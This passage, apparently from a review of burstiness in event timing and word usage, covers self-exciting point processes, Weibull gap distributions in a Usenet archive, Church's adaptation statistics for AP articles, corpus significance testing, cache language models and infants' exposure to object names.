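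The heavy tails remained. For a user with 200 calls, the burstiness parameter B fell from 0.202 to 0.174, and for one with 3,197 calls it fell from 0.469 to 0.254. Cycles thus account for a good part, but not all, of the busier user's burstiness.

The method estimates the cycle from the same calls it then adjusts, which can lower B artificially. If the cycle is set to the length of the whole record, every adjusted gap is equal and B is −1. With a weekly cycle, the record contains 17 repetitions, so the problem is smaller, but some of the reduction in B may still be an artefact.

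Jo and colleagues suggest that the remaining burstiness may come from the way people carry out tasks. Their result shows that a regular timetable alone does not explain burstiness, but it does not contradict Malmgren's model, which includes sessions as well as cycles.

### Models with memory

In another family of models, each event makes further events more likely. Alan Hawkes introduced the standard version in 1971. The rate at time t is

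r(t) = ν + Σ a e^(−c(t − tᵢ)),

where ν is a constant background rate and the sum runs over all past events. Each event raises the rate by a, and the increase fades at a speed set by c. An event directly triggers a/c others on average, and those can trigger more. If a/c is 0.8, a background event starts a cluster of 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5 events on average, including itself.

Masuda, Takaguchi and colleagues (2012), in *Self-exciting point process modeling of conversation event sequences*, fitted this model to face-to-face conversations of 210 employees in two Japanese companies, excluding nights. The model reproduced the spread of gaps well but not the correlation between one gap and the next, which varied much more from person to person than the model allowed. In a Hawkes process of this form, stronger triggering raises both the spread and the correlation.

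Longer memory can reduce clustering. *Correlated bursts and the role of memory range* (Jo, Perotti and colleagues, 2015) describes a related model in which B was highest when the simulated person remembered roughly the last 30 to 50 events. With a much longer memory, the many small contributions added up to an almost steady rate, and the events again looked like a Poisson process.

Memory can also affect behavior without being detectable in the record. *Impact of memory on human dynamics* (Vazquez, 2007) assumes that people speed up or slow down in proportion to their average past rate. The resulting rate depends only on time, so someone without memory whose rate changed in the same way would produce the same kind of record. Vazquez applies the model to Darwin and Einstein, who wrote more and more letters as they aged, but acknowledges that the reason was probably their growing fame.

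### Hidden context and triggering

Fame and a shop's opening hours are both contexts that change the rate of events. In a Hawkes process, by contrast, events trigger further events. These two causes of clustering are hard to tell apart.

Suppose one hour in ten is busy for an office worker. The chance of sending an email is 30% in each minute of a busy hour and 1% in each minute of a quiet hour. Once the type of hour is known, each minute is independent of the others. The table gives the chance of an email in a given minute, depending on whether the worker sent one in the previous minute of the same hour.

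| What an observer knows about the hour | After an email | After no email |
|---|---|---|
| It is busy | 30% | 30% |
| It is quiet | 1% | 1% |
| Nothing | 23% | 3% |

An observer who doesn't know whether an hour is busy will find a second email over seven times more likely after seeing a first, but only because the first is evidence that the hour is busy. Busy hours make up a tenth of the time and produce 77% of the worker's emails.

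A second worker has no busy hours, but sending an email reminds this worker of other messages to send. The chance that this worker sends an email is 23% in the minute after an email and 3% otherwise. Both workers send the same number of emails on average, and the last row of the table is true of both. But ten minutes after an email, if the hour has not ended, the first worker's chance is still 23%, while the second worker's is back to the overall average of 4%. This difference would shrink if the second worker's reminders lasted longer.

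Some of the models above fit both descriptions. Masuda and colleagues class Malmgren's sessions as self-excitation, because one email leads to more. Malmgren and colleagues note that the same model can describe a person who switches between two hidden states, writing emails and not writing them. Karsai and colleagues suggest that a single task can set off a burst of calls, and cite evidence that people mostly contact one person during a burst. The task is a context for all the calls, though each call may also prompt the next.

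### What activity logs can decide

A list of message times is enough to rule out a constant rate, and often a fixed weekly timetable or independent gaps between messages. It is harder to tell whether earlier messages triggered later ones or a changing context led to the cluster. *A Review of Self-Exciting Spatio-Temporal Point Processes and Their Applications* (2017) cites a proof by Hawkes and Oakes that any self-exciting process with a stable, finite rate is equivalent to background events at random times, each with its own cluster of offspring events.

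In that review's terms, a burst of emails from one session and a chain of emails that prompt one another can be the same process.

*The statistical physics of discovering exogenous and endogenous factors in a chain of events* (2020) shows that a Hawkes model cannot separate triggering from a fluctuating environment if the effect of an event lasts about as long as the fluctuations, or longer. If an email prompts others for an hour and the worker's workload also changes from hour to hour, the email times alone are not enough to tell which of the two produced a cluster. Researchers are still developing methods for this problem. *Detecting Mutual Excitations in Non-Stationary Hawkes Processes* (2026) offers what it describes as the first theoretical guarantees for learning parts of such models when background rates change.

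Changes in record-keeping can look like changes in behaviour. Between 1928 and 1933, Einstein appears to have sent more than half his letters several at a time. But in 1928 he also hired a secretary, Helen Dukas, who kept copies of his letters more systematically.

Other kinds of data would help more than longer lists of times. Malmgren and colleagues propose recording when people are at the computer or have their email program open, which would make the sessions visible. The log of the discussion site Reddit shows which comments start a thread and which follow up on others, so researchers can treat the starting comments as outside influence and model the follow-ups as triggered. An experimenter could also send people extra messages at random times and count the emails they write afterwards. Because the timing would be unrelated to how busy the recipients were, any increase would come from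 the extra messages.

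## Two words in an online discussion group

Unlike a list of message times, the archive of talk.origins also shows what people wrote. In this group on Usenet, a network of message boards older than the web, about 50,000 people argued about evolution and creationism. Altmann and colleagues took the group's posts from September 1986 to March 2008, about 200 million words, and measured the gaps between occurrences of each of the 2,128 words that appeared more than 10,000 times.

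In the discussion group, "theory" and "also" each occur about once every 820 words, or roughly 244,000 times in all, so word frequency alone doesn't distinguish them. But "theory" occurs in clusters separated by long gaps, while "also" is spread almost at random.

The gaps are counted in words, so a night when nobody posts doesn't lengthen them. This removes the daily rhythms that complicate the study of emails. Altmann and colleagues mention an earlier study of blogs and news feeds that measured gaps in clock time. It found the same distribution for different types of words, probably because the distribution reflected when people updated the pages.

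Counting in words requires joining the posts into one continuous text. Pierrehumbert explains that the researchers grouped the posts by thread and ordered the threads by the date of their first post. They removed spam and threads in other languages. They also removed marked quotations from earlier posts, since a reply that quotes a post repeats its words. Grouping by thread probably makes words look burstier than strict time order would, because it separates conversations that ran in parallel.

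### The lengths of the gaps

Randomly permuting all the words in the archive would give each word very nearly the gaps of a Poisson process, with a share of e^(−τ/μ) longer than τ, where μ is the mean gap. Altmann and colleagues replace this exponential with a stretched exponential, also called a Weibull distribution, in which the share is

F(τ) = e^(−aτ^β).

The shape parameter β lies between 0 and 1. The word's frequency fixes the parameter a, so only β is left to fit. When β = 1, the formula is the ordinary exponential. A lower β means more short gaps and more very long ones, so burstier words have lower values of β, whereas they have higher values of the burstiness parameter B.

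The fitted β is 0.46 for "theory" and 0.85 for "also", which correspond to a B of about 0.43 and 0.08. The fitted curves give these shares of gaps:

| Length of gap | "theory" | "also" | A word placed at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 82 words (a tenth of the mean) | 40% | 14% | 9.5% |
| Over 2,460 words (three times the mean) | 8.5% | 6.5% | 5% |
| Over 8,200 words (ten times the mean) | 1.4% | 0.05% | 0.005% |

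The top row is the least reliable because grammar and sentence structure affect gaps shorter than about 50 words, and the curve doesn't fit those gaps well.

Altmann and colleagues report a median R² of 0.993 for the Weibull fits, where 1 is a perfect fit. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the plain exponential has an R² of 0.990 for "also" even though it underestimates the frequency of gaps of over 8,200 words by a factor of about ten. A better test is to plot −ln F(τ) against τ with both axes logarithmic. For a Weibull distribution, −ln F(τ) = aτ^β, so the plot is a straight line with slope β. The data for the two words follow such lines over almost three powers of ten.

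Statistical significance is also a poor guide to how bursty a word is. Moore and Altmann (2026), in *Constrained surrogates for arbitrary families of continuous probability distributions*, tested the exponential baseline on Darwin's *The Voyage of the Beagle*. For each word, they generated 999 random sets of gaps with the same number and total length as the real ones. Among words with 30 gaps, "interest" was close to the baseline and "strait" was far burstier. "Chapter" was far more regular, because Darwin's chapters are of similar length and each opens with the word. But for words with more gaps, smaller departures from the baseline counted as significant. The talk.origins words each occur over 10,000 times, so nearly all of them would probably differ significantly from the baseline, and the value of β is more informative.

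Burstiness also makes a word's frequency harder to estimate from a sample. If the gaps are independent, the number of occurrences in a long stretch of text has a variance of about (σ/μ)² times that of a randomly placed word, where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the gaps. The factor is 1.4 for "also" and 6.4 for "theory". Estimating the frequency of "theory" therefore takes over six times as much text as it would if every word were an independent draw.

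### The chance of using a word again

To explain the Weibull shape, Altmann and colleagues propose a model in which the chance of using a word depends only on t, the number of words since its last use:

m(t) = aβt^(−(1−β)).

A gap is longer than τ only if the word appears at no position up to τ. The probability of this is the product of the factors 1 − m(t), which is close to e^(−Σm(t)). The sum is approximately aτ^β, which gives the Weibull formula. This model is called a renewal process because it starts over each time the word occurs.

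With the fitted values, the chance that the next word is the one in question is as follows.

| Words since last use | "theory" | "also" | A word placed at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 385 | 1 in 655 | 1 in 820 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1,340 | 1 in 925 | 1 in 820 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 4,630 | 1 in 1,310 | 1 in 820 |

Research on human memory has found that forgetting follows a similar power law, which Altmann and colleagues cite in support of their model. But the chance of a word recurring would fall over time even if nobody remembered anything, because topics change. After 100 words without "theory", the discussion is probably still about theories, but after 10,000 it has probably moved on. Altmann and colleagues note that their model is formally a special case of a Poisson process whose rate varies at random. As with emails, the gaps alone don't show whether one use prompts the next or both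 come from the same context.

### From names to logical words

Values of β in talk.origins range from about 0.2 to 0.9, even among words of similar frequency. Among words that occur once every 2,000 to 3,000 words, "once", "certainly", "instead" and "seem" have a β of about 0.8, while "design", "selection", "intelligent" and "Wilkins" have a β of 0.4 or less. The usual distinction between grammatical words and words with content doesn't explain this difference, since "certainly" and "seem" have content but are spread about as evenly as many grammatical words.

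Altmann and colleagues instead sorted the words into four classes taken from formal semantics, the branch of linguistics that uses logic to analyze meaning.

| Class | Examples |
|---|---|
| 1. Names of particular things | Darwin, God, Africa |
| 2. Predicates, including relations | religion, blue, fundamentalists |
| 3. Operators and modifiers | forty, everyone, listen |
| 4. Operators of a higher level | supposedly, perfectly, the |

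A name refers to one thing. A predicate such as "blue" combines with a thing to make a statement that is true or false. "Everyone" applies to predicates, as in "everyone dies", and "supposedly" can modify other modifiers. Many words fit more than one class, and the researchers assigned each of these words to the lowest class in which it commonly occurs.

Burstiness falls from class 1 to class 4. β is 0.39 for "God" (class 1), 0.45 for "fundamentalists" (class 2) and 0.56 for "listen" (class 3). Class accounts for 32% of the variance in β and the logarithm of frequency for 26%, so class is the better predictor, but neither predicts a word's β precisely.

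Comparisons between pairs of words support the ordering. In 103 of 116 pairs matched for frequency, a class 3 verb was less bursty than a common noun. In 37 of 47 pairs such as "perfect" and "perfectly", the adverb was less bursty than the adjective it came from.

The proposed reason is that logical words fit almost any subject. Pierrehumbert's example is "forty", which is as useful in a conversation about onions as in one about books or houses. Moving every "forty" in the archive to a random place would hardly change the word's pattern, while doing the same with "Darwin" would change its pattern a great deal.

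Pierrehumbert then tested this idea on 43 verbs and the nouns formed from them, such as "argue" and "argument". In all but two pairs the noun was burstier than the verb, and as a group these nouns were as bursty as other nouns of the same frequency. The logical explanation has trouble accounting for this, because anything people can measure has a measurement, so "measure" and "measurement" should suit equally many contexts. Pierrehumbert suggests that a noun turns an event into something people can go on to discuss. "Evolution", unlike "evolve", also names a theory whose truth the group could debate.

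### Why "oxygen" comes in bursts

A word can be more or less bursty than the thing it names. Oxygen is always present, but the word "oxygen" appears in the archive in bursts. Its β is about 0.25, near the bottom of the range, which corresponds to a B of nearly 0.8. The word "email" has a β of about 0.5, which makes it less bursty than emails themselves often are. The gaps between emails are often close to a power law, which would correspond to a β near 0.

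Topics in talk.origins come and go regardless of whether the things being discussed are physically present. Oxygen is always around, but it matters to some arguments about evolution and not to most, so the word appears many times during one discussion and then not at all for a long while.

A word's β is specific to the discussions in which it is measured. In talk.origins, "flood" has a β of 0.28 and "moment" has a β of 0.66, although both are common nouns. Noah's flood was a recurring point of dispute there between the biblical and scientific accounts. Pierrehumbert expects that "moment" might be much burstier in a physics group, where it is a technical term.

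*On the origin of long-range correlations in texts* (Altmann, Cristadoro and Degli Esposti, 2012) reports the ratio σ/μ, which is 1 for a Poisson process, for words in ten books. In *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, "hatter" and "quite" each occur 55 times, but the ratio is 4.98 for "hatter" and 1.29 for "quite". The ratio for "Alice" is only 0.89, so the word occurs slightly more regularly than chance would predict, even though it is also a name and its semantic class would suggest a bursty word. Alice is present throughout the story, while the Hatter appears in only a few scenes. In *The Jungle*, a novel told in the third person, the ratio for "I" is 6.1, probably because the word is concentrated in a few long stretches of speech.

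If words cluster because topics do, different words on the same subject should cluster together. Degli Esposti and Montemurro (2026), in *Semantic burstiness across principal directions of textual variation*, looked for this in 28 literary and scientific texts. They represented each word as a point defined by 300 numbers, computed beforehand from other texts, so that words with related meanings lie close together. They then found the 20 directions along which each book's words varied most. In *War and Peace*, one direction runs from conversational words such as "really" and "yourself" to "regiment", "infantry" and "cavalry".

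Along each direction, they counted the most extreme 5% of words at one end as events and measured the gaps between them. For the military end, the gaps had a σ/μ of 1.88, compared with about 0.975 expected by chance. In all 28 texts, all 20 directions were burstier than in shuffled versions. But the events on the military direction include every repetition of "regiment", so part of the effect is the burstiness of single words. A stricter test would count only the first use of each word in a passage.

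### Where the renewal model fails

In a renewal process, the length of one gap carries no information about the next, but Altmann and colleagues report positive correlations between neighbouring gaps in talk.origins. These correlations are usually below 0.2 and decline slowly as the gaps compared get further apart. Short gaps therefore tend to occur near other short gaps, and clusters of "theory" occur near each other more often than the model predicts. This also makes the word's frequency harder to estimate, so the factor of 6.4 above is probably too low.

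Gaps can follow a strong pattern even when the correlation between neighbouring gaps is small, as they did for the Wikipedia editor. Altmann and colleagues use the size of the correlations to judge how well the renewal model approximates the real process. They did not report burst sizes, which would have been a more sensitive check.

The model also treats every word separately. Pierrehumbert points to evidence that a topical word makes words with related meanings more likely, and suggests that "evolve" and "evolution" should therefore occur in the same bursts. In the renewal model, the chance of "evolution" depends only on how long ago "evolution" last appeared, even if "evolve" has just appeared.

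Outside talk.origins, the Weibull curve also fits frequent words well in a Linux discussion group, a Portuguese documentary novel, *War and Peace*, Newton's *Principia* and the three Obama–McCain debates of 2008. The *Principia* has lower values of β than the others, which Altmann and colleagues attribute to its many technical terms. *Vocabulary Growth Fundamentals* (2026) uses the model to study how many different words a text of a given length will contain. The comparison of semantic classes is less well supported, because it comes from one group devoted to one controversy, and the smaller collections had too few words to repeat it.

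### A different curve for novels

Another group of researchers found a different distribution in books. Corral, Ferrer-i-Cancho and Díaz-Guilera (2009), in *Universal Complex Structures in Written Language*, studied eight texts in English, French, Spanish and Finnish. They divided each gap by the average gap for its word, which puts rare and common words on the same scale, and then pooled words of similar frequency. For verbs in *Clarissa*, an eighteenth-century novel of almost a million words, the pooled gaps followed a gamma distribution. If θ is the rescaled gap, its density is proportional to

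θ^(−0.4) e^(−0.6θ).

The same curve fitted verbs or adjectives in the other texts, with some variation in the exponents.

Like the Weibull distribution, this curve has more short gaps than chance would produce. But beyond the average gap it falls off almost like an ordinary exponential, so it has fewer extremely long gaps than the Weibull curve for "theory". Its B is about 0.13, between the values for "also" and "theory". Corral and colleagues found the opposite of clustering at distances below about ten words, because writers avoid repeating a word within a sentence.

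Twelve of the 315 nouns and ten of the 34 pronouns examined in *Clarissa* did not fit. Most of these, including "mother", "brother", "uncle" and "her", followed a broader curve that corresponds to a B of about 0.36. The exceptional nouns mostly refer to people who matter to the plot, which agrees with the finding from talk.origins that words for particular entities are the burstiest.

The two studies conflict less than their formulas suggest. Corral and colleagues claim that the shape of the curve does not depend on a word's frequency, while Altmann and colleagues found that β varies greatly from word to word. But pooling many words hides differences between them, and Corral and colleagues acknowledge that many individual verbs and adjectives deviate from the common curve. The average of different Weibull curves also need not be a Weibull curve.

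### Why letters look random

"Prince" is a bursty word in *War and Peace*, with a σ/μ of 3.86. The letter "e" in the same book shows no sign of burstiness. Its σ/μ is 0.83, and the distribution of its gaps falls off exponentially. But every "prince" contains an "e", so the letter should show some trace of the word's clustering.

Altmann, Cristadoro and Degli Esposti found it by counting occurrences in windows of increasing length and measuring how quickly the variance of the counts grew. For a symbol placed at random, a window ten times longer has ten times the variance. For "prince" the variance grew by a factor of about 48, and for "e" by about 25. Passages rich in "e" therefore tend to occur near other such passages, even over thousands of characters, which researchers call a long-range correlation.

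When the researchers shuffled the gaps between occurrences of "prince", most of the correlation remained, so it came from the unequal lengths of the gaps. When they shuffled the gaps between "e"s, the correlation disappeared, so it came from the order of the gaps, whose lengths are unremarkable. Earlier measurements that found letters close to a Poisson process covered only gap lengths and neighbouring gaps, and a slow drift over many gaps hardly affects either.

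This is because a letter belongs to many words. A scene without the prince may go 10,000 characters without the word "prince", but its other words contain about a thousand "e"s, so the gaps between "e"s stay short. The frequency of "e" still varies slightly from one scene to the next because the scenes use different words. The same reasoning applies to a word such as "so", which people use when discussing many topics.

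Altmann, Cristadoro and Degli Esposti tested this explanation by altering the texts in two ways. In the original *War and Peace*, making the window ten times longer raised the variance for letters by a factor of 25 on average. When they shuffled the words, the factor dropped to about 13. When they instead kept the word order but gave each word a random new spelling, used every time the word appeared, the factor was still about 21. The correlation therefore depends mostly on word order and only a little on spelling.

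Text can have long-range correlations without telling a story. Montemurro and Pury (2002), in *Long-range fractal correlations in literary corpora*, found them in an abridged Webster's dictionary from 1913. Shuffling the entries removed the correlations, probably because alphabetical order had put many related words next to each other.

Long-range correlation in the sequence of common and rare words is not enough to make topics bursty. Degli Esposti and Montemurro rearranged the words of each text in a way that kept this correlation but no longer grouped words with related meanings in the same passages. In *War and Peace*, they measured the burstiest direction of meaning at the end with words for physical action, such as "walked" and "sat". Its σ/μ was 2.02 in the novel, 0.99 in the rearranged version and 0.97 after an ordinary shuffle.

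## A politician's name in newspaper articles

Manuel Noriega ruled Panama until the United States invaded the country in December 1989. The Associated Press often mentioned him over the next two years. If its articles are cut in half, about 0.6% of the halves contain his name. If words occurred independently, the name would appear in both halves of about 1 article in 28,000. Kenneth Church (2000), in *Empirical Estimates of Adaptation*, found that it actually appears in both halves of about 1 in 220.

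Church split each article in the middle and recorded whether each half contained a given word, so he did not need to measure gaps. The counts below are for "hostages" in the AP articles of 1990.

| | In the second half | Not in the second half |
|---|---|---|
| **In the first half** | 638 | 505 |
| **Not in the first half** | 557 | 76,787 |

Overall, 1.5% of articles contain the word "hostages" in their second half. Among articles with the word in the first half, 56% (638 out of 1,143) also have it in the second, compared with 0.7% of the rest. Church calls this change in probability adaptation.

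When the first half of an article mentioned Noriega, the second half also did 71% of the time in 1990 and 80% in 1991. If p is the chance of finding the name in one half, the chance of finding it in both is about 0.75p, compared with p² under independence. With p at 0.006, the measured value is 0.0045, while p/2 is 0.003 and p² is 0.000036. Church therefore describes the chance of two Noriegas as closer to p/2 than to p².

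The gap between independent sampling and real articles is larger for rarer words. If one name is ten times rarer than another, independent sampling would make two mentions of it in an article a hundred times rarer, but in the AP articles they are only about ten times rarer. "Aristide", the name of a Haitian politician, appeared in only 0.06% of second halves in 1990, but in 90% when the first half also contained it. Across the whole vocabulary, Church found that a word's frequency strongly affects the chance of a first mention but hardly affects the chance of a second once the first has occurred.

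Splitting articles in the middle is arbitrary, so Church also tried other split points and a different calculation, which divides the number of articles with at least two mentions by the number with at least one. The results usually agreed within a factor of two, a small difference compared with the hundredfold increase for "Noriega".

### Names and ordinary words

"Kennedy" and "except" are about equally common in AP articles, but they repeat very differently. These are Church's figures for 1990.

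| Word | Share of all second halves | After a mention in the first half | After no mention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noriega | 0.79% | 71% | 0.26% |
| Kennedy | 1.2% | 27% | 0.91% |
| except | 1.6% | 4.9% | 1.6% |
| John | 6.8% | 18% | 5.9% |

Even "except" is three times as likely to appear in an article once it has been used there. Part of this increase probably reflects length, since a long article has more room for any word to recur. First names repeat much less than surnames. Sarkar, Garthwaite and De Roeck (2005), in *A Bayesian mixture model for term re-occurrence and burstiness*, suggest that an article about George Bush gives his full name once and then calls him Bush.

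Search engines can use this difference. They commonly give more weight to words that occur in few documents. In *Inverse Document Frequency (IDF)*, Church and Gale (1995) compared "somewhat" and "boycott", which each occurred about 1,000 times in the AP articles of 1989. The number of articles containing "boycott" was further from what chance would predict, and "boycott" is the better search term.

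Once a word appears in an article, related words also become more likely. Church used the first half of each article as a search query and collected the words in the best-matching articles. In articles from 1991, "peace" appeared in 50% of second halves when the first half contained it, 6.2% when only the matching articles contained it, and 0.9% when neither did. This supports Pierrehumbert's expectation that words with related meanings share the same bursts.

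### How a mixture of rates produces repetition

The simplest model of counts per article is the Poisson formula that Clarke applied to bombs, with articles in place of map squares. It fits badly even for the word "said". Church counted "said" in the Brown Corpus, a collection of 500 American texts, and found more than 15 uses in many news and fiction texts and almost none in many academic ones.

A two-Poisson model assumes that there are two kinds of article. A share q of them uses the word at a rate λ₁ and the rest at a rate λ₂, so the chance of exactly k mentions is

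P(k) = q·λ₁ᵏe^(−λ₁)/k! + (1 − q)·λ₂ᵏe^(−λ₂)/k!.

Suppose 1% of articles are about a certain politician and mention him three times on average, while the rest average one mention per 200 articles. Within each group, mentions are independent. For 100,000 articles, this model predicts the following numbers.

| Articles | At least one mention | At least two | Chance of a second after a first |
|---|---|---|---|
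| 1,000 about the politician | 950 | 801 | 84% |
| 99,000 others | 494 | 1 | 0.25% |
| All 100,000, two rates | 1,444 | 802 | 56% |
| All 100,000, one rate with the same average | 3,435 | 60 | 1.7% |

A first mention of a politician's name makes a second more likely only because it is evidence that the article is about that politician, much as one email was evidence of a busy hour.

Real articles don't divide into just two kinds, and Sarkar and colleagues note that the two-Poisson model often underestimates how many documents use a word exactly twice. Church and Gale therefore also let the rate vary continuously from one document to another. If the rates follow a gamma distribution, the counts follow a negative binomial distribution, which *Variable Word Rate N-Grams* fits to word counts in 2,583 documents. If the gamma distribution has shape r, one mention in the first half of an article,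 rather than none, multiplies the expected number of mentions in the second half by (r + 1)/r. This factor is 101 if r is 0.01 and 1.1 if r is 10.

Slava Katz instead modeled whether a word appears separately from how often it repeats. His 1996 model has three probabilities: that a word appears in a document, that it appears again after one use, and that it appears again after two or more. If these are 1%, 60% and 70%, the word appears an average of 1 + 0.6/(1 − 0.7) = 3 times in documents that contain it. This separation fits Church's finding because only the first probability has to depend strongly on the word's overall frequency.

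None of these models account for where mentions occur within a document. Sarkar and colleagues model the gaps between mentions as a mixture of two exponential distributions, one for long gaps and one for the short gaps within a cluster. If a document ends before the next mention, the model treats the gap as longer than the remaining text. They fitted the model to 1% of an AP collection.

| Word | Average long gap, in words | Average short gap, in words |
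|---|---|---|
| Noriega | 86,281 | 57 |
| boycott | 105,630 | 111 |
| somewhat | 75,245 | 4,350 |
| Kennedy | 14,641 | 99 |
| except | 21,552 | 8,496 |

The short gaps distinguish "boycott" from "somewhat" and "Kennedy" from "except" as clearly as Church's probabilities do. But the fit also classes 91% of the gaps after "Noriega" as long, which is hard to reconcile with the name returning in the second half of an article about three times in four. The average gaps therefore seem more reliable than the estimated shares of short and long gaps.

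### A model of all the words in a document

The usual statistical model for sorting documents by topic is the multinomial, which draws every word of every document on a topic from the same fixed probabilities. *Modeling Word Burstiness Using the Dirichlet Distribution* (Madsen, Kauchak and Elkan, 2005) instead uses the Dirichlet compound multinomial, which draws a separate set of probabilities at random for each document and then draws the document's words from them.

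The model has one positive parameter, α_w, for each word w. If w accounts for x of the first n words of a document, the chance that it comes next is

(α_w + x)/(A + n),

where A is the sum of the parameters for all words. Suppose α_w is 0.01 and A is 100, so that the word starts with a chance of 1 in 10,000. One use in the first 50 words raises this to 1.01/150, or about 1 in 149. If every parameter were 100 times larger, the starting chance would be the same, but one use would raise it only to about 1 in 5,000. Small parameters therefore make words bursty.

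Madsen and colleagues tested the model on about 19,000 messages from 20 online discussion groups. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words a model would be choosing among at each position, so lower is better. Perplexity fell from 5,311 with the multinomial to 2,609 with the model. Accuracy at sorting messages into the right group improved much less, from 85.3% to 89.0%. The multinomial reached 89.3% with established adjustments, one of which takes the logarithm of each word count so that the tenth use of a word counts for less than the first.

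The model can't fully reproduce Church's results. Two words with the same expected frequency have the same α, so using either word once raises its chance of appearing again by the same amount, even if one is a name like "Kennedy" and the other is "except". Madsen and colleagues acknowledge that the model cannot set each word's burstiness separately.

### Repetition and vocabulary growth

Every repeated word takes a place that a new word could have filled. The number of distinct words in a document grows more slowly than its length, a regularity known as Heaps' law. *Modeling Statistical Properties of Written Text* (Serrano, Flammini and Menczer, 2009) explains burstiness and Heaps' law with the same mechanism.

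Their model starts each document with all words ranked from most to least common. It picks a rank at random, with Zipfian probabilities that favour the top ranks, and outputs the word at that rank. Then it reorders the words by how often they have appeared in the document so far. A rare word that appears early moves from perhaps 20,000th place to near the top, where the model is likely to pick it again.

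Once a document has used v different words, they occupy the top v ranks, so a new word appears only if the model picks a rank below those. If the probability of rank r is proportional to r^(−s), with s above 1, the chance of a new word is proportional to v^(1−s). The vocabulary of a document with n words then grows as n^(1/s). Serrano and colleagues put s between 1.5 and 2, so doubling a document's length adds 41% to 59% to its vocabulary. Drawing words independently from a Zipfian distribution also slows vocabulary growth, but not as much.

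The model can carry over the counts of the top-ranked words from one document to the next to represent topics that several documents share. Serrano and colleagues chose the number of words so that pairs of simulated documents were about as similar as real ones. This number was zero for pages from a general web directory, and it averaged about 9 for corporate web pages and about 199 for Wikipedia articles. The researchers attribute the high number for Wikipedia to its uniform encyclopedic style, so the number reflects more than shared topics.

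In this model, using a word once makes it more likely to be used again, whereas in the two-Poisson model its rate depends only on the kind of article. As with emails, we can't tell from the counts alone which model is closer to how people write.

### False differences between collections of text

Linguists often test whether a word is more common in one collection of texts than in another. *Significance Testing of Word Frequencies in Corpora* (Lijffijt, Nevalainen and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of "Matilda" in the fiction section of the British National Corpus, a collection of modern British English. The name occurs 56.7 times per million words in texts by men and 20.2 times in texts by women. A chi-squared test, which treats every word as an independent draw, gives a probability below 1 in 10,000 that so large a difference would arise by chance.

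But only 5 of the 409 texts contain the name, and all 408 uses by men are in a single text. Three tests that treat each text as an independent unit give probabilities between 19% and 78%.

To find out how common this problem is, Lijffijt and colleagues took the first 2,000 words of each of 400 texts and randomly divided the texts into two equal groups. They did this 500 times, testing 3,302 words each time. Since only chance separates the groups, a sound test should give a p-value below 5% in about 5% of the divisions, below 10% in about 10%, and so on. The chi-squared test failed this check for 57.6% of the words, and the log-likelihood ratio test, which also assumes independent words, failed for 65%. The three text-level tests failed for 3.6% to 4.8% of the words, all of them infrequent and unevenly spread. These percentages are the shares of words for which a test was unreliable, not false-alarm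 rates.

When the researchers instead assigned individual words to the two groups at random, the chi-squared test no longer exaggerated any word's significance. The clustering of words within texts had caused the exaggeration.

A test based on the gaps between uses of a word failed for 16.3% of words in the experiment with whole texts. The test allows the gaps to vary widely but assumes that they are independent, a weakness it shares with the renewal model of talk.origins.

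Very common words can also be bursty. The words "for" and "I" each occur nearly 900,000 times in the British National Corpus, but "I" is far more concentrated in certain texts. In *Analyzing Word Frequencies in Large Text Corpora using Inter-arrival Times and Bootstrapping*, Lijffijt, Papapetrou and colleagues (2011) calculated how many times each word would have to occur in a 2,000-word text to be unusually frequent at the 1% level. If words are assumed to occur independently, the threshold is 29 for both. Comparing whole texts raises it to 37 for "for" and 110 for "I".

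They also compared *San Francisco Call* articles from three periods between 1900 and 1909. At the 0.1% significance level, the test that assumes independent words flagged 373 words as unusually frequent in one period or another, while the text-level test flagged 185.

Such errors can suggest patterns that aren't there. In the fiction texts, the chi-squared test indicates that men use "back", "down", "out" and "up" more than women do, which a linguist might interpret as an interest in spatial orientation. The text-level test does not support a difference for any of these words. Mildenberger (2023) writes in *Assessing keyness using permutation tests* that researchers comparing collections still routinely ignore the uneven distribution of words.

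### Predicting the next word

Speech recognition engineers have used repetition in their work. A recogniser must choose between words that sound alike, such as "peace" and "piece", and a language model helps by estimating which word is likely to come next. A standard model around 1990 was the trigram model, which estimates the next word from the previous two, using frequencies from a large collection of text. Its probabilities don't depend on how often the current document has already used a word.

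A cache language model adds a second estimate, based only on recent words. Jelinek, Merialdo and colleagues (1991), in *A Dynamic Language Model for Speech Recognition*, combined the two as

P(word) = c·P_recent(word) + (1 − c)·P_fixed(word),

with c between 0.07 and 0.28. Suppose c is 0.1 and the fixed model gives "language" a chance of 1 in 10,000. If the word occurs 10 times in the last 1,000 words and P_recent is simply its share of them, the combined chance is 0.1 × 0.01 + 0.9 × 0.0001, which is about 11 times higher.

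On three sets of documents from an insurance company, the cache lowered perplexity by 8% to 23%. Jelinek and colleagues then tested the cache on 14 documents that five people dictated to a recogniser. It reduced errors by about 5% in the first 300 words of a document and by 24% after 500 words, when it had more text to draw on. The documents averaged about 360 words, so the 24% figure comes from the few long ones. The speakers also had to correct the recogniser's mistakes, so the cache contained only the right words.

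Clarkson and Robinson (1997) made the influence of each past word fade with distance, which lowered perplexity by 14% compared with a trigram model on text from several subject areas. Their other method, which trained a separate model for each topic and weighted the models to suit the text, lowered perplexity by 24%. In their test, adapting to the topic helped more than tracking individual words.

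Church's measurements show a weakness in adding a cache this way. If "Kennedy" and "except" have each occurred once recently, the cache raises their chances by the same amount, although "Kennedy" is far more likely to return. Church instead divided words into three groups: those in the first half of an article, those in similar articles, and all others. He then used the measured probabilities for each group to predict which words the second half would contain. This gained an average of 0.75 bits of information per word over using each word's overall frequency. It worked best on lists, such as cities with their temperatures, and worst on round-ups of the day's news, where the second half is almost never about the same subject as the first.

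## The objects a child sees and the words a child hears

A child learning to talk sees objects and hears words in clusters. To record both, researchers attach a small camera with a microphone to a baby's hat for the family to use at home.

### Names and objects at mealtimes

Clerkin and Smith (2022), in *Real-world statistics at two timescales and a mechanism for infant learning*, used 67 hours of such video from 14 infants aged 7 to 11 months. Parents chose when to record and didn't know the researchers were interested in words or meals. The researchers picked out 87 mealtimes, averaging 11 minutes each, and took one image every five seconds. Adults then listed the most obvious objects in each image and transcribed what people said near the baby.

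The analysis covers 40 kinds of object whose names children learn early, such as tables, cups and bananas. The researchers chose them because the object or its name was especially common in the recordings. On average, an object came into view in 45% of the mealtimes, but someone said its name in only 7%. For the ten objects most often in view, the figures were 83% and 8%. In a labelled image dataset, by contrast, every picture comes with the name of an object it shows.

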